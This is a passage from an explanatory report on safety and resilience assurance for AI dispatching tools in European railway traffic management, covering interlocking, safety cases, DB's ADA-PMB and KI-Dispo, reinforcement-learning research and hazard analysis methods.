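# Safety and resilience assurance for AI in railway traffic management

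## How railway traffic is controlled and what safety assurance means

Railway traffic management means deciding, minute by minute, which train uses which stretch of track. Trains cannot steer around each other and need a long distance to stop, so railways allocate track in advance through a timetable. When there is a delay or blockage, control-centre staff change the order, times or tracks of trains during operation, which is called *rescheduling*. They use a *traffic management system*, software that compares train movements with the timetable, predicts conflicts between trains and supports or makes decisions on order, route and time. Some European railways have begun pilot projects that add artificial intelligence (AI) to this software to predict conflicts or propose ways to resolve them.

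*Assurance* means giving people who did not build a system good grounds for believing that it does what its makers claim. For example, a railway assures a new dispatching tool by submitting test results, analyses and operating rules to an independent assessor who can find fault with them. How much evidence the assessor should ask for depends on the harm a wrong output can cause. If an AI system sends the wrong train first, the error may only delay some passengers by ten minutes, but the same output could bring a train to a place where people are working, depending on what equipment and staff act on the output before the train moves.

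### One train, from timetable to rails

Suppose a passenger train is due at a junction at 10:12 and a long freight train at 10:16. The timetable planners gave each train its own slot, and they could reject any operator's request that overlapped with a slot already taken.

On the day, the passenger train runs six minutes late, and both trains now need the junction within two minutes of each other. The traffic management system detects this conflict from position reports and displays it. *Traffic CS* (Golebniak, Kemkemer and colleagues, 2025) describes the architecture that Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, plans for future control systems. In this architecture, the real-time part of the traffic management system issues an operational plan for every train run and updates it after a delay, for instance with a new route. The software can discard a plan that breaks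 one of its own rules, but it does not directly control signals or *points*, the movable rails that lead a train from one track to another.

The *dispatcher*, the person who decides the order and routing of trains in an area, now has to choose whether the freight train goes or waits. *Requirements Specification for Automated Decisions and Decision Support for Traffic Management optimisation* (Tahamtan, 2023) describes current practice at European infrastructure managers, the companies that run the track. Dispatchers watch one or more systems at once and rely on experience and predefined rules, because the knock-on effects of a choice are hard to predict in a complex network. A train operator may request a decision about its own trains, but the infrastructure manager's dispatcher makes the final decision.

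The *signaller* sets the routes that carry out the dispatcher's decision. DB InfraGO, the German infrastructure company, calls this person the signal setter. On some railways, one person does both jobs. Signallers can hold back a route that the dispatcher wants, for example because a track gang has possession of the line. Software often handles the routine work by sending route requests for each train as the timetable or updated plan requires.

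Every request for a route goes to the *interlocking*, the safety system that prevents any combination of signals and points that would allow conflicting train movements. *Railway Signalling Principles* (Pachl, 2021) explains that a signal guarding a junction normally stands at stop. Before the signal can clear, a route must be set, which locks the points in the proper position and locks out all conflicting moves, and detection equipment must confirm that the track is free. Either a human operator or an automatic route-setting system can start this process, so railways already use machines to request routes. AI changes how those requests are generated.

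Once the interlocking has locked the route, the signal clears or, on lines with radio-based control, the train receives a *movement authority*, which is permission to run to a specific location. *Train protection* is equipment that brakes a train if it goes faster or farther than permitted. The driver can also brake for anything visible on the line, but this is a weak last defence because, as Pachl points out, a train on all but slow lines generally needs more distance to stop than its driver can see.

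Sources differ on where automatic route setting belongs. Lamm, Parrilla Ayuso and Díaz Serrano (2025), in *Autonomous Route Setting (AnRS) conceptual studies*, describe it as a function integrated into the interlocking, while Railway News' *The Digital Navigator* (2025) puts it in an operational layer above. For the planned European architecture, Golebniak and colleagues allocate all safety-critical functions to a single trackside protection system and leave the execution of plans to a subsystem outside it. This is partly to save money, because the expensive work of safety approval then falls mainly on one subsystem. The separation matters for AI because a planner outside the protection system does not have to meet that system's standard of proof. The allocation is provisional, and if a safety-critical function is identified within plan execution, where it belongs will need further analysis.

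Railways also use a scale of *grades of automation*, in which a grade 1 train has a driver and train protection, and a grade 4 train has no staff on board. Lamm and colleagues note that the scale covers only train driving and leaves out planning and signalling, so we can infer little from a fully automatic metro line about how much authority software has over the order of trains on a main line.

### Why a bad decision normally costs minutes

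If the dispatcher, or an AI system, sends the freight train first, the passenger train waits at a red signal and loses more time. If someone requests routes for both trains at once, the interlocking grants one and rejects the other. This check doesn't depend on which train should go first or who made the request. The equipment should make a dangerous route impossible, so that safety no longer depends on a signaller never requesting one. Railway News' *Railway Interlocking Systems Explained* traces this idea to nineteenth-century collisions. A very poor sequence of decisions can still produce a deadlock, with two trains facing each other on a single line and every passing track full. Nobody is hurt, but passengers may wait an hour while staff back a train out.

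Accident records are consistent with this account but cannot prove it. Lamm and colleagues reviewed 3,614 European railway accident and incident reports from 2002 to 2023 and found that 80, about 2 per cent, were directly connected to the operation of the interlocking. These included ten collisions and five near misses. The percentage does not measure risk, because the database holds only what national bodies reported, and reporting habits vary. The study also gives two different totals for Germany, 522 in its text and 231 in its table. The pattern in the collisions and near misses is more useful than the percentage. Lamm and colleagues attribute them in general to human error, with people bypassing the technical protection or working where it did not apply.

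This happens most often in *degraded mode*, which is operation under special procedures after equipment has failed, often with fewer technical protections. For example, when a signal will not clear, a dispatcher or signaller can tell the driver by radio to pass it at stop. The interlocking then no longer prevents the movement, and safety depends on whether the dispatcher or signaller correctly understands the state of the line. If an AI system supplies that information or proposes the movement, its errors can lead to an accident much more directly than before the failure, even though its software has not changed.

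Missing restriction data can also undermine train protection. A *temporary speed restriction* is a lower limit for a temporary condition such as track maintenance. Train protection can enforce it only if the restriction is in its data. If a restart or a faulty transfer wipes the entry, the equipment will work as designed but enforce the wrong speed limit. In the planned European architecture, according to Golebniak and colleagues, the operational plan covers train movements, restrictions for maintenance and construction works, and warning measures during those restrictions. A traffic management system that omits an entry from this plan could in principle leave someone unprotected. Each installation's hazard analysis needs to establish whether a later check would catch the omission, and classifying the planner as not safety-critical does not settle that question.

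People on the track are the hardest to protect because the usual detection equipment does not register them. A track circuit runs electrical current through the rails and detects a train when its axles connect one rail to the other. A person standing on the track does not make that connection. Some inspection and maintenance vehicles do not make it reliably either, and Pachl notes that staff then have to protect the section themselves by securing the signals at stop. An unexpected reroute can endanger track workers even when the interlocking has found the route free of other trains. Golebniak and colleagues provide for a separate interface between traffic control and a trackworker safety system, which suggests that route logic alone is not enough to protect workers.

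### Safety of people and continuity of service

When a wire in a track circuit breaks, the section shows as occupied, the signal stays red and trains queue behind it. Railway engineers count this as a success because any interruption of the current leads to a safe state, while passengers in the queue would call it a failure. Both are right, but they are judging different things. *Safety* concerns harm to people, and *continuity of service* concerns whether trains keep running and how late they are.

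Railways can keep the two apart because they have a safe fallback state, in which all trains stop. Air traffic control and power grids have no equivalent, since an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air and shutting down a grid endangers people who depend on its supply. Findings about AI in those control rooms need to be adapted before they apply to a railway, because a failure that would endanger an aircraft may only delay a train if the interlocking is working.

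Under Tahamtan's requirements, a mature system for resolving conflicts should be available 99.9 per cent of the time, excluding planned maintenance. That allows almost nine hours of unplanned outage a year, which is tolerable because there is a fallback. If the recommendation component fails, conflict detection and the safety functions should keep working while dispatchers resolve conflicts by hand. The requirements also set a higher availability target for conflict detection than for conflict resolution, which is sensible because dispatchers who get no proposal still know about the conflict if detection is working.

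The separation is not complete. A long stoppage leaves crowded trains standing between stations, where passengers may climb out onto the track, and it gives control room staff more telephone calls and special permissions to handle. A tool that normally affects only punctuality can therefore help create conditions in which dispatching errors become dangerous, if it contributes to a large enough disruption.

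### The vocabulary of a safety argument

A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to an accident, such as a cleared signal in front of an occupied track. A *failure mode* is a particular way a component or function can go wrong. Pachl describes one that leads to this hazard. Heavy rust on the rails can stop a train's axles from completing the electrical connection, so the occupied section shows as clear. To counter this, most railways require a minimum number of trains, typically one a day, to run over each section. If a day passes without one, the next train has to enter on sight unless staff can check the section by other means.

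A *tolerable hazard rate* is the highest hourly rate at which a railway accepts a hazard caused by a technical function. For example, if the rate were one false clear signal per billion hours, a single installation would produce one about every 114,000 years on average, and a network of 10,000 such installations would produce one about every eleven years. A *safety integrity level* (SIL) is a grade from 1 to 4 for how dependable a safety function must be, with 4 the strictest. Interlocking is a SIL 4 system, according to Thales' *railway interlocking goes digital*, a manufacturer's account of its own product.

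Engineers cannot establish failure rates this low by running the equipment and waiting. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *t* hours is e^(−λt). To rule out rates above 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95 per cent confidence, that probability has to fall to 0.05, which gives *t* = ln 20 / 10⁻⁹, or about three billion hours without a dangerous failure. Engineers instead rely on circuits that fail to the safe state, duplicated computers, and logic simple enough to check case by case. A large trained model is poorly suited to such checking, which is the strongest technical reason for keeping AI out of the protection system and letting it plan from outside.

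A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument for an AI recommender might be that its proposals reach the points only through a signaller and a working interlocking, with interface tests as evidence and degraded mode excluded from the stated use. This exclusion matters as much as the rest, because the same software needs a different argument for a different use.

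*Robustness* is the ability to keep deciding well when inputs are wrong, missing, unusual or manipulated. For example, a robust tool still proposes a workable order of trains when one train's position report arrives thirty seconds late. A *perturbation* is a change to an AI system's inputs, whether made by accident, by an attacker or by a tester, such as a tester deliberately delaying that report. *Resilience* is the ability to limit a loss of performance after a disturbance and to recover from it. A network shows resilience when trains are back on timetable by evening after a blockage at noon. An AI system shows it when its proposals return to their usual quality soon after a corrupted data feed is corrected. Either can happen without the other, so a claim of resilience needs to name the system it describes. Some authors also use the term more narrowly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based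 Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) ties the resilience of an AI system to preventing, responding to and recovering from deliberate attacks.

Some terms come from AI. *Reinforcement learning* trains a decision-making program by trial and reward, usually in a simulator. The program might dispatch trains through the same junction many thousands of times, scoring points when they are punctual. This produces a *policy*, the trained rule that maps what the system observes to the action it takes, for example from the positions and delays of two trains to "hold the freight train". A *runtime guard* is a separate, simpler component that checks each output and blocks any that break a stated rule, such as a ban on sending trains onto a closed track.

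### Three degrees of AI authority

An AI system can inform staff, for example by predicting that two trains will meet at a junction, and leave the response to them. It can recommend an order for the trains while a person decides. Or it can set routes itself, sending requests to the interlocking without waiting for approval. Published schemes divide these levels slightly differently. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, who cover railways, air traffic and power grids together, use three levels: full human control, which includes both information and advice; joint decisions, in which the human and the AI can each act; and full AI-based control. Tahamtan's scheme starts at recommendation and separates systems that act on their own into those that wait a set time for a veto and those that act at once.

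If a system only informs staff, the railway needs to prove how well it forecasts. The railway can replay past traffic, count missed conflicts and false alarms, and check that staff notice when the system stops working. A wrong forecast mostly causes delay, as long as dispatchers keep their other sources of information. Nobody should use the forecast as evidence that a line is clear.

When an AI system recommends actions, the railway has to show that the proposals are good and also that a dispatcher can tell a bad one from a good one in the time available. Tahamtan suggests measuring quality by the share of recommendations that dispatchers accept or by comparing delay minutes with a period before the system arrived. The acceptance rate is the weaker measure, because a tired dispatcher who approves everything produces a perfect score. GridOptions, a tool in a power-grid control room, takes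 a more cautious approach. It offers operators several different plans for dealing with grid congestion up to 24 hours ahead and lists the advantages and disadvantages of each. Leyli-abadi and colleagues hold that operators should explore more advanced forms of collaboration only after GridOptions has demonstrated reliability, robustness and explainability. The same order of steps applies to railways, and Tahamtan's requirements follow a similar one, with offline tests first and human approval of each proposal after that. However, railway dispatchers can have much less time than grid operators, with only minutes to decide when two trains are closing on a junction.

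When the AI system sets routes itself, nobody filters its output before it reaches the interlocking. Under Tahamtan's requirements for very short-term decisions, the system may change when a signal clears or the length of a movement authority, and it should trigger the request within five seconds of receiving its data. Staff may have a veto period, which each railway can set anywhere from a few minutes down to zero. At zero, automatic operation with a veto is the same as fully automatic operation, so a safety case that relies on the veto has to state the period and show that a person can use the veto within it.

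Even then the system sends requests, which the protection system can reject. When the interlocking works and the data are complete, the extra proof needed is therefore mainly about service. The railway has to show that the software does not run the network into deadlock, and that it copes with rare situations as well as with the common ones on which developers tuned it. For safety, the railway has to show what the software does where protection has gaps, such as when a signal has failed, a restriction is missing from its data or people are on the line, and how it detects that it should stop acting. Leyli-abadi and colleagues require that the combined human-AI system can fall back after a fault to lower levels of automation, down to detailed control by a person. On a railway, somebody in the control room must therefore still be able to dispatch the area by hand at short notice, probably during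 disruption.

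## How AI systems make dispatching decisions

Train A is due at a single-track section at 10:00 but is expected there at 10:03, based on its latest position report. Train B is due at the other end at 10:05 and is on time. Each train needs six minutes to cross the section and one more to clear it, so the second train can enter seven minutes after the first. If A goes first, it enters three minutes late and B enters at 10:10, five minutes late, for a total delay of eight minutes. If B goes first, it enters on time, but A waits until 10:12 and is twelve minutes late. A dispatcher who wants the least total delay sends A first.

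Which train should go first depends on how accurate the forecast is. If A arrives *x* minutes later than 10:03, sending it first causes 8 + 2*x* minutes of total delay, because B has to wait longer too, while sending B first still causes 12. The options are equal when *x* is 2. If A arrives at 10:06, sending it first causes 14 minutes of delay and is the wrong choice. If the railway gives B priority by counting a minute of its delay as more than 1.8 minutes of A's, B should go first even when the forecast is exact.

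One conflict has two possible train orders. Twenty independent conflicts have 2²⁰ combinations, about a million, and thirty have about a billion. Real conflicts also affect one another, since a train that waits at one junction reaches the next late and meets different trains there. Software can deal with this in two main ways. An *optimiser* searches for a good plan from scratch each time it runs. A reinforcement-learning system does most of its computing during training and then applies the trained policy quickly. Deutsche Bahn (DB), the German state-owned railway group, has both kinds of tool in its control rooms.

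### ADA-PMB, an optimiser with learned hints

DB InfraGO is piloting ADA-PMB, an optimiser that recommends train orders and tracks to dispatchers. *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes how it works.

An optimiser represents the two-train conflict using the entry times *t*_A and *t*_B and a yes/no choice of which train goes first. Train A cannot enter before 10:03 or train B before 10:05, and the second train must enter at least seven minutes after the first. Within these rules, the optimiser minimises (*t*_A − 10:00) + (*t*_B − 10:05).

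ADA-PMB solves a much larger problem of this type, covering all trains in an area. It first builds a snapshot of the current situation from operations centre data: a detailed map of tracks, signals and stopping places, any closed sections, the timetable, the latest train positions and the routes that the interlocking has already set. It then works out which routes each train could take, which routes exclude each other and how fast each train could run. Speeds alone create many options, because every train in the model must be able to stop at each main signal and accelerate away again. In a simplified example, Zieger and Richta count ten possible speed profiles for one train between two signals.

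The optimiser chooses each train's path, speed profile and place in the order. It minimises total delay at customer stops, weighted by train priority, subject to constraints on running times, train sequence and the technical conditions for safe operation. It has 60 seconds because trains keep moving while it calculates.

Sixty seconds is often too short to find the best plan and prove that it is the best. The optimiser therefore tracks the delay in the best plan it has found so far and a lower bound, which is a delay it has proved no plan can beat. The difference between them is the *optimality gap*. If the best plan so far has 100 minutes of delay and the bound is 92, the gap is 8 per cent, so a perfect plan could reduce the delay by at most that much. ADA-PMB passes a plan on only if the gap is 10 per cent or less; otherwise, the run produces no recommendations.

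The gap compares a plan with other possible plans for the same data, so it cannot show that the data are wrong. In the two-train example, an optimiser using the 10:03 forecast would send A first and report a gap of zero, even if A was actually going to arrive at 10:06.

The software uses machine learning to save time. Before each run, it prepares *hints* that point the optimiser towards plans that are likely to be good. Most of the traffic has not changed since the last run, so simple rules pick out the parts of the previous solution that still fit. For the remaining trains, a model trained on past traffic situations and their recorded solutions predicts a speed profile. In slides from September 2025, Richta (2025), who heads DB InfraGO's team for operational algorithms, puts the gain from these learned hints at up to about 10 per cent. Her team also trained a model to predict when two trains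 should swap places, but left it out because it brought no significant gain.

The optimiser can ignore a hint. A bad hint can slow the search or steer it towards an acceptable plan when a slightly better one exists, but it cannot make the optimiser accept a plan that breaks a constraint. This makes the learned part of ADA-PMB much easier to assure than a learned model that picks the train order directly. An assessor still needs to know how often runs miss the 10 per cent target, since bad hints could make misses more frequent, perhaps when traffic is unusual.

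When a plan is ready, the situation it describes is up to a minute old. ADA-PMB therefore compares the plan with the current state of trains and infrastructure and tries to follow the planned speeds and times as closely as the new situation allows. It then turns the result into recommendations, such as an overtaking move or a change of track, each specifying the trains, the place and the time left to act. In the version that Zieger and Richta describe, the recommendations appear in a separate window, and a dispatcher who agrees with one telephones the signal setter.

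One optimiser cannot cover all of Germany within the time limit, so DB InfraGO divides the network into areas. It usually plans about 20 minutes ahead, or further on single-track lines where the passing places are far apart. An example target is for at least 90 per cent of optimiser runs in peak traffic to reach the 10 per cent gap. The optimisers for neighbouring areas exchange results, so if one area's plan has a fast train overtaking a slow one, the next area's plan uses the new order. The exchange covers only trains entering an area, and the optimisers finish at different times. Zieger and Richta acknowledge that the combined plan may not be the best for the whole network and may take several runs to settle. A recommendation near a boundary may therefore rest on a neighbouring area's plan that has since changed.

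### Where ADA-PMB runs and what it achieves

Zieger and Richta list six pilot areas without naming them, but the traffic figures in Richta's slides make it possible to match them to places with reasonable confidence. In the table below, "mixed" means that urban, local, long-distance and freight trains share the same tracks.

| Train journeys a day | Traffic | Probable location | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
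| 1,800 | Urban only | Berlin S-Bahn | 2020 |
| 500 | Mixed | Frankfurt–Hanau | November 2022 |
| 2,200 | Mixed | Frankfurt–Riedstadt-Goddelau | Mid-2023 |
| 950 | Mixed | Stuttgart–Plochingen | April 2023 |
| 900 | Urban only | Munich S-Bahn, central section | October 2023 |
| 500 | Mixed | Munich S-Bahn, two outer branches | February 2024 |

By September 2025, the Berlin pilot had ended and DB InfraGO had added three more lines: Löhne to Bad Bentheim, Munich to Lindau, and the line through the Kinzig valley east of Frankfurt.

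The main evidence of benefit comes from merging movements around Frankfurt. DB InfraGO compared 7,183 cases in which trains ran in the recommended order with 3,048 in which they did not. On average, trains in the first group did about 100 seconds better against their timetable, though the difference varied widely between locations. *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (Richta and Deutsch, 2024) had already reported the same 100 seconds in March 2024, so the figure is not evidence about the newer pilots. It may also overstate the effect of the advice, because dispatchers chose which recommendations to follow. If they tended to reject recommendations in situations that were already going badly, those situations account for part of the 100 seconds. A railway could isolate the effect of the advice by hiding recommendations for randomly chosen conflicts and comparing the results.

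### Why DB InfraGO rejected pure machine learning

Zieger and Richta object to a system that relies on machine learning alone because it is hard to explain why the system chose a particular solution and hard to prove that the solution is optimal. These problems matter especially to DB InfraGO because it runs the tracks for competing train companies and must not discriminate between them. If a freight company complains that its trains always wait, DB InfraGO has to be able to show that it applied the same rules to everyone.

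Richta (2025) explains in *Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* that DB InfraGO could disclose how ADA-PMB works to the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator responsible for fair access to the tracks, because the optimiser has a written objective and written constraints. She describes the agreement with the regulator as essential for extending the tool's use.

Like machine-learning systems, ADA-PMB is partly opaque, because it relies on a commercial solver that Zieger and Richta call a black box. The solver is acceptable because its answer can be checked without following the search. Anyone with the data can test whether the plan obeys the constraints and how much delay it causes, and the bound shows how much better another plan could be. A reinforcement-learning system also has a written objective, its reward, but training produces a policy that only approximates that objective. The policy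 might treat one type of train worse than others because that type was rare in training. An assessor could test for this statistically, but passing the tests would not prove that the policy is fair in every case.

Zieger and Richta also say that pure machine learning usually struggles with mixed traffic, but they report no experiment to support this. They reject simple rule-based methods too, because these usually settle conflicts between pairs of trains one at a time. Solving one conflict can create another, and these methods don't show how far the overall result is from the best one.

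### How reinforcement learning handles a conflict

A reinforcement-learning program receives an *observation*, chooses an *action* and receives a *reward*. In the two-train example, the observation could be each train's distance from the single track and its current delay. The possible actions are to let A in or to hold it. The reward could be the total delay with a minus sign, so sending A first gives −8 and sending B first gives −12. On a larger network, the effect of a decision may appear only half an hour later at another station, so the program adds up the rewards over a simulated period and adjusts its policy to increase the sum.

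After many simulated runs with different arrival times, the policy should learn to hold A whenever A is likely to arrive after 10:05, without anyone programming in the formula 8 + 2*x*. But it will only learn this reliably if the simulator produces enough late arrivals. If a signal fails in a way that never occurred in training, the policy will still choose an action, with no bound to indicate how good that action is. Developers can make the policy more reliable by training it on a wider range of disturbances.

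The main attraction of AI in dispatching is speed. *Building the Traffic Management of the Future with Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the German rail digitalisation programme Digitale Schiene Deutschland, argues that the computing time of conventional optimisation typically grows exponentially with the number of trains, which makes it too slow for larger networks. The programme tested a combination of reinforcement learning and optimisation on a simulated part of the network around Magdeburg. In each of seven scenarios, a section of line suddenly became impassable, and the software had to reroute trains and recalculate two hours of traffic.

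The seven scenarios had 20 to 35 trains each, and the new method took about 10 to 20 seconds regardless of the number of trains. Digitale Schiene Deutschland reports significantly better results than with traditional optimisation in six of the seven scenarios. This is encouraging, but the range is too narrow to show how the method would perform with several hundred trains. ADA-PMB, an optimiser already used in live control rooms, handles similar numbers of trains, though it plans much less far ahead. Its busiest area has 2,200 journeys a day, or about 30 in an average 20-minute period.

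Optimisation has also become faster. FP1 MOTIONAL's *Real Time Intelligence* (2026) presents demonstrations from a European research project on traffic management. Software developed for ÖBB Infra, the Austrian infrastructure manager, resolved simulated conflicts involving up to 79 trains in under 10 seconds, using search and planning methods without a trained policy. Hacon, a Siemens company, produced conflict-free plans for the next two hours within 20 seconds by splitting the problem into lines, stations and successive time periods. Neither demonstration used the Magdeburg scenarios, so the results don't establish which approach is better, but they weaken the claim that conventional methods are too slow for areas of this size.

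### Flatland and Maze-Flatland

Much research on reinforcement learning for railways uses *Flatland*, an open-source simulator. It represents a railway as a grid of cells and moves trains in discrete time steps. At each step a train can carry on as it is, stop, move forward, or turn left or right. Trains share the tracks and sometimes break down temporarily. A train counts as deadlocked if it cannot move for the rest of the simulation.

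Castagna, Zahlner and colleagues (2026) found in *Towards Autonomous Railway Operations* that a common way of training in Flatland gives a single policy plenty of practice at driving trains but little at deciding when to let them onto the network. Departing and moving forward are the same action in this approach, and fewer than 15 per cent of forward actions are departures. A badly timed departure can block many other trains.

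*Maze-Flatland* divides the work between two policies. The departure policy decides whether a waiting train leaves or holds for another step. It observes how full the map is and how much time remains, and it compares the waiting train's two shortest paths with those of trains already running, counting the cells they share and measuring the distance to a possible clash. After departure, the routing policy decides at each switch whether the train follows its planned path, takes another one or stops. It observes the track ahead and what the first train on each possible path observes. A separate controller skips pointless decisions and excludes impossible moves.

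A planning program tried out sequences of actions in the simulator, and the policies learned to imitate the successful ones, so training relied less on blind trial and error than the name "reinforcement learning" suggests. Castagna and colleagues trained the routing policy first, on gradually harder maps, until more than half of the trains reached their destinations with 15 trains on the map, and then froze it. The departure policy started by copying a simple rule, which held any train with an immediate conflict ahead, and improved on it in scenarios with 10, 20 and 50 trains. The training data excluded trains that failed to arrive. This gives the policies good examples to copy, but it probably also means they learn little about recovering once something has gone wrong.

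Castagna and colleagues tested Maze-Flatland with 7, 10, 20, 50 and 80 trains on maps of roughly 30 by 30 cells, with 50 random runs at each level. With 7 or 10 trains, most methods performed similarly, and a conventional planner that had won an earlier Flatland competition brought the most trains to their destinations. In denser traffic, Maze-Flatland did better than the methods they compared it to, and they report nearly twice as many arrivals.

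Even so, only about half of the 80 trains arrived at the highest density. On average, no more than four were in deadlock. Most of the others that failed to arrive never left, because the departure policy held them back until they no longer had time to finish. Delays for the trains that arrived also increased with density. In a test with the learned routing policy but no control over departures, performance matched the full system up to 10 trains and then fell, with about as many deadlocks as a method that takes the shortest route. Much of the benefit in dense traffic therefore comes from keeping trains off the network. A real railway might accept that during a severe disruption, but it would have to account for the passengers on the cancelled trains.

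The test conditions somewhat favoured Maze-Flatland. All trains ran at the same speed, which puts about 64 of the 80 on the map at once, compared with a peak of about 46 when speeds differ. Castagna and colleagues chose this setting to create dense traffic, but two of the competing methods were designed for mixed speeds, and both did worse than in their original tests. The chance of a breakdown also fell as the number of trains rose, from 1 in 540 to 1 in 7,200. If that chance applies to each train at each step, every level had roughly one new breakdown per 80 to 90 steps across the whole map. The results therefore show how the system copes with more trains, but little about how it copes with more frequent breakdowns.

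Flatland is much simpler than a real control room. Castagna and colleagues assume perfect communication between trains and no shortage of staff or vehicles, and they leave safety out of the problem. Their system is designed to get as many trains as possible to their destinations, while ADA-PMB minimises delay, so the published figures cannot show which performs better.

### KI-Dispo for suburban trains

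KI-Dispo is DB's reinforcement-learning assistant for suburban rail. Its users work for DB Regio, DB's regional train operator, so they decide about their own trains and vehicles but can only request changes that affect track use.

Richta and Deutsch describe a simulated copy of the network, used for training, and a recommender that suggests ways to prevent conflicts. The tool can show a dispatcher the expected effect of an action up to an hour ahead, and the dispatcher keeps full authority to act. This use avoids much of DB InfraGO's difficulty with machine learning because a train operator dispatching its own services does not have to prove to a regulator that it treated competitors equally, and because suburban trains vary less than the trains on a main line.

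According to the news site Pitane Blue (2023), the tool avoided 58,000 minutes of delay in one year on the Stuttgart, Rhine-Main and Munich networks, or about 160 minutes a day across all three. The article does not explain how DB estimated how much delay there would have been without the tool, so the number is a company claim rather than a measured effect.

How widely it is used is also uncertain. Pitane Blue reported in 2023 that it was running on all three networks and that Berlin would follow later that year. Deutsche Bahn's undated *Artificial intelligence at DB* describes its introduction in Rhine-Main and Munich as still under way. In August 2025, Richta named only Stuttgart and Munich as places where DB Regio's control centres use it.

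### From recommending to setting routes

Existing automatic route setting follows a plan or fixed rules. Lamm and colleagues propose *autonomous* route setting, in which the system receives a goal and works out how to reach it. They call a system autonomous if it adapts to changing conditions, can work without outside intervention, and keeps learning. They describe the systems now under consideration in the rail sector as highly automated at best. They derive test situations from real accidents in Sweden, Poland and Norway, and propose to evaluate the concept first on paper and then in a laboratory.

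Continuous learning would be the hardest criterion to reconcile with railway approval. If a policy changes in service, the tests done before its approval were run on an earlier version. A railway could instead collect new experience, train a new version offline and repeat the tests before installing it.

Lamm and colleagues also describe an earlier German attempt to move control away from central signal boxes. Trains on secondary lines were to request their own routes by radio, but the pilot line still had no approval by 2004, and the developers had underestimated the cost of the radio system. That project did not use AI, but any new system that changes who requests a route would face the same problems.

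Some of the software demonstrated in FP1 MOTIONAL applies solutions itself instead of only recommending them. ÖBB's software shows a countdown for each conflict and applies its own solution when the countdown ends, unless the dispatcher intervenes. Mermec, an Italian supplier, built a mode that detects and resolves conflicts without human intervention. The Italian infrastructure manager evaluated it at technology readiness level 5, meaning that it has been validated in a realistic environment but is not yet in regular operation. Indra's software, tested in a virtual laboratory with Estonian data, resolves conflicts automatically while there are many of them, then returns control to the dispatcher, who can draw on experience to choose from a wider range of solutions.

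The Spanish supplier Enyse uses two large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. One proposes a solution, the other challenges it, and a person has to validate the result. The second model is a useful check only if it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first, and Enyse's demonstration includes no error rates for either.

In a Swedish test closer to everyday operation, a traffic controller on the line between Alvesta and Kalmar used a tool called RTTP Updater in real time, with passenger trains running. A learned model estimates how long each train will take to reach the next passing place, and an optimiser then updates the plan. A poor running-time estimate can make the optimiser choose the wrong passing place, as the wrong arrival time did for trains A and B, whereas a poor hint from the learned part of ADA-PMB mostly adds computing time.

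### What is in use

The table gives the latest status found for each system. ADA-PMB and KI-Dispo may have spread or changed since 2025.

| System | Method | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| KI-Dispo | Reinforcement learning | In use at DB Regio in Stuttgart and Munich (August 2025) |
| ADA-PMB | Optimisation with learned hints | Pilot in live control rooms in four regions (August 2025) |
| RTTP Updater, Sweden | Learned running times and optimisation | Real-time test with passenger trains (May 2026) |
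| ÖBB and Indra | Automatic conflict resolution | Simulation or virtual laboratory (May 2026) |
| Digitale Schiene Deutschland | Reinforcement learning with optimisation | Simulation (February 2024) |
| Maze-Flatland | Reinforcement learning | Simplified simulator (2026) |
| Autonomous route setting | Concept without a finished system | Laboratory demonstration in preparation (February 2025) |

Digitale Schiene Deutschland plans to put its traffic management software into operation on the Stuttgart S-Bahn in 2029, according to its undated project description, *capacity and traffic management system*. The software would work there with automatic train operation and digital interlockings.

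All these examples are European, so they don't show how far railways in China, Japan or North America have progressed with AI dispatching. Lamm and colleagues list driverless lines in Tokyo, Sydney and Montréal, but these are examples of automated driving, not dispatching.

With both German tools, people still decide whether to act on a recommendation, but the number of people involved is already changing. ADA-PMB's recommendations normally pass through a dispatcher and then a signal setter. On parts of the Munich–Lindau line, no dispatcher supervises the traffic, and signal setters there began using the recommendations themselves in summer 2025. Richta describes this as the first use of its kind. The signal setter is the only person who reviews the recommendation before requesting the route, and also has to check that the movement is safe.

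## How failure modes are found

Before signal setters act on an AI recommendation, somebody has to work out how it could go wrong. Engineers often begin by meeting to list the risks they can think of and the faults they remember from similar equipment. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024), a paper from the US Department of Transportation and NASA, points out that there may be little operating experience with AI to draw on. This makes systematic methods more important, because they take analysts through the design step by step and rely less on memory.

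### Three ways to search a design

In *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts go through a system part by part and write down how each part can fail, how the failure affects the rest of the system and how anyone would notice. One entry might cover the data feed that delivers train positions. If the feed stops, the software may keep the last known positions and go on forecasting that train A will arrive at 10:03, although A is standing at a station. The dispatcher will notice only if the screen shows how old each position is. Analysts then rank the entries, usually by severity and likelihood, to decide what to fix first.

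FMEA works well for servers, network links and power supplies, whose failures engineers know from experience. It quickly shows whether one broken part is enough to cause harm. It is weaker when two minor failures coincide, or when every part works as specified and the result is still wrong.

In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team combines each flow in the system with a fixed set of guide words. Chemical engineers developed the method for liquids and gases in pipes, but it also suits messages between computers. For a report of train A's position, "missing" means that no report arrives, and "late" means that the report describes where A was three minutes ago. "Part of" could mean that the report gives A's position without its length, and "other than" could mean that the report belongs to a different train with the same number. The team then discusses the possible causes and consequences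 of each deviation. The guide words prompt people to consider cases they would otherwise skip. However, the team usually examines one deviation at a time, and the results depend on who takes part.

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and John Thomas described in a 2018 handbook, examines the commands that control a system. Analysts first state which losses they want to prevent and which hazards could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls the system, with commands going down and feedback coming up. For each command, they ask when giving it, not giving it, giving it at the wrong time or stopping it too soon would create a hazard. Finally, they look for what could cause each of these cases, especially missing or misleading feedback. STPA can find problems that FMEA misses, because a command can be unsafe even when nothing has broken. It doesn't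 produce probabilities, and it cannot find dangers involving someone who is missing from the diagram, such as a track worker.

### "Let train A go first"

Trains A and B from the earlier example are expected at opposite ends of the single-track section at 10:03 and 10:05. Sending A first causes eight minutes of total delay and sending B first causes twelve, so the AI system should recommend "let train A go first".

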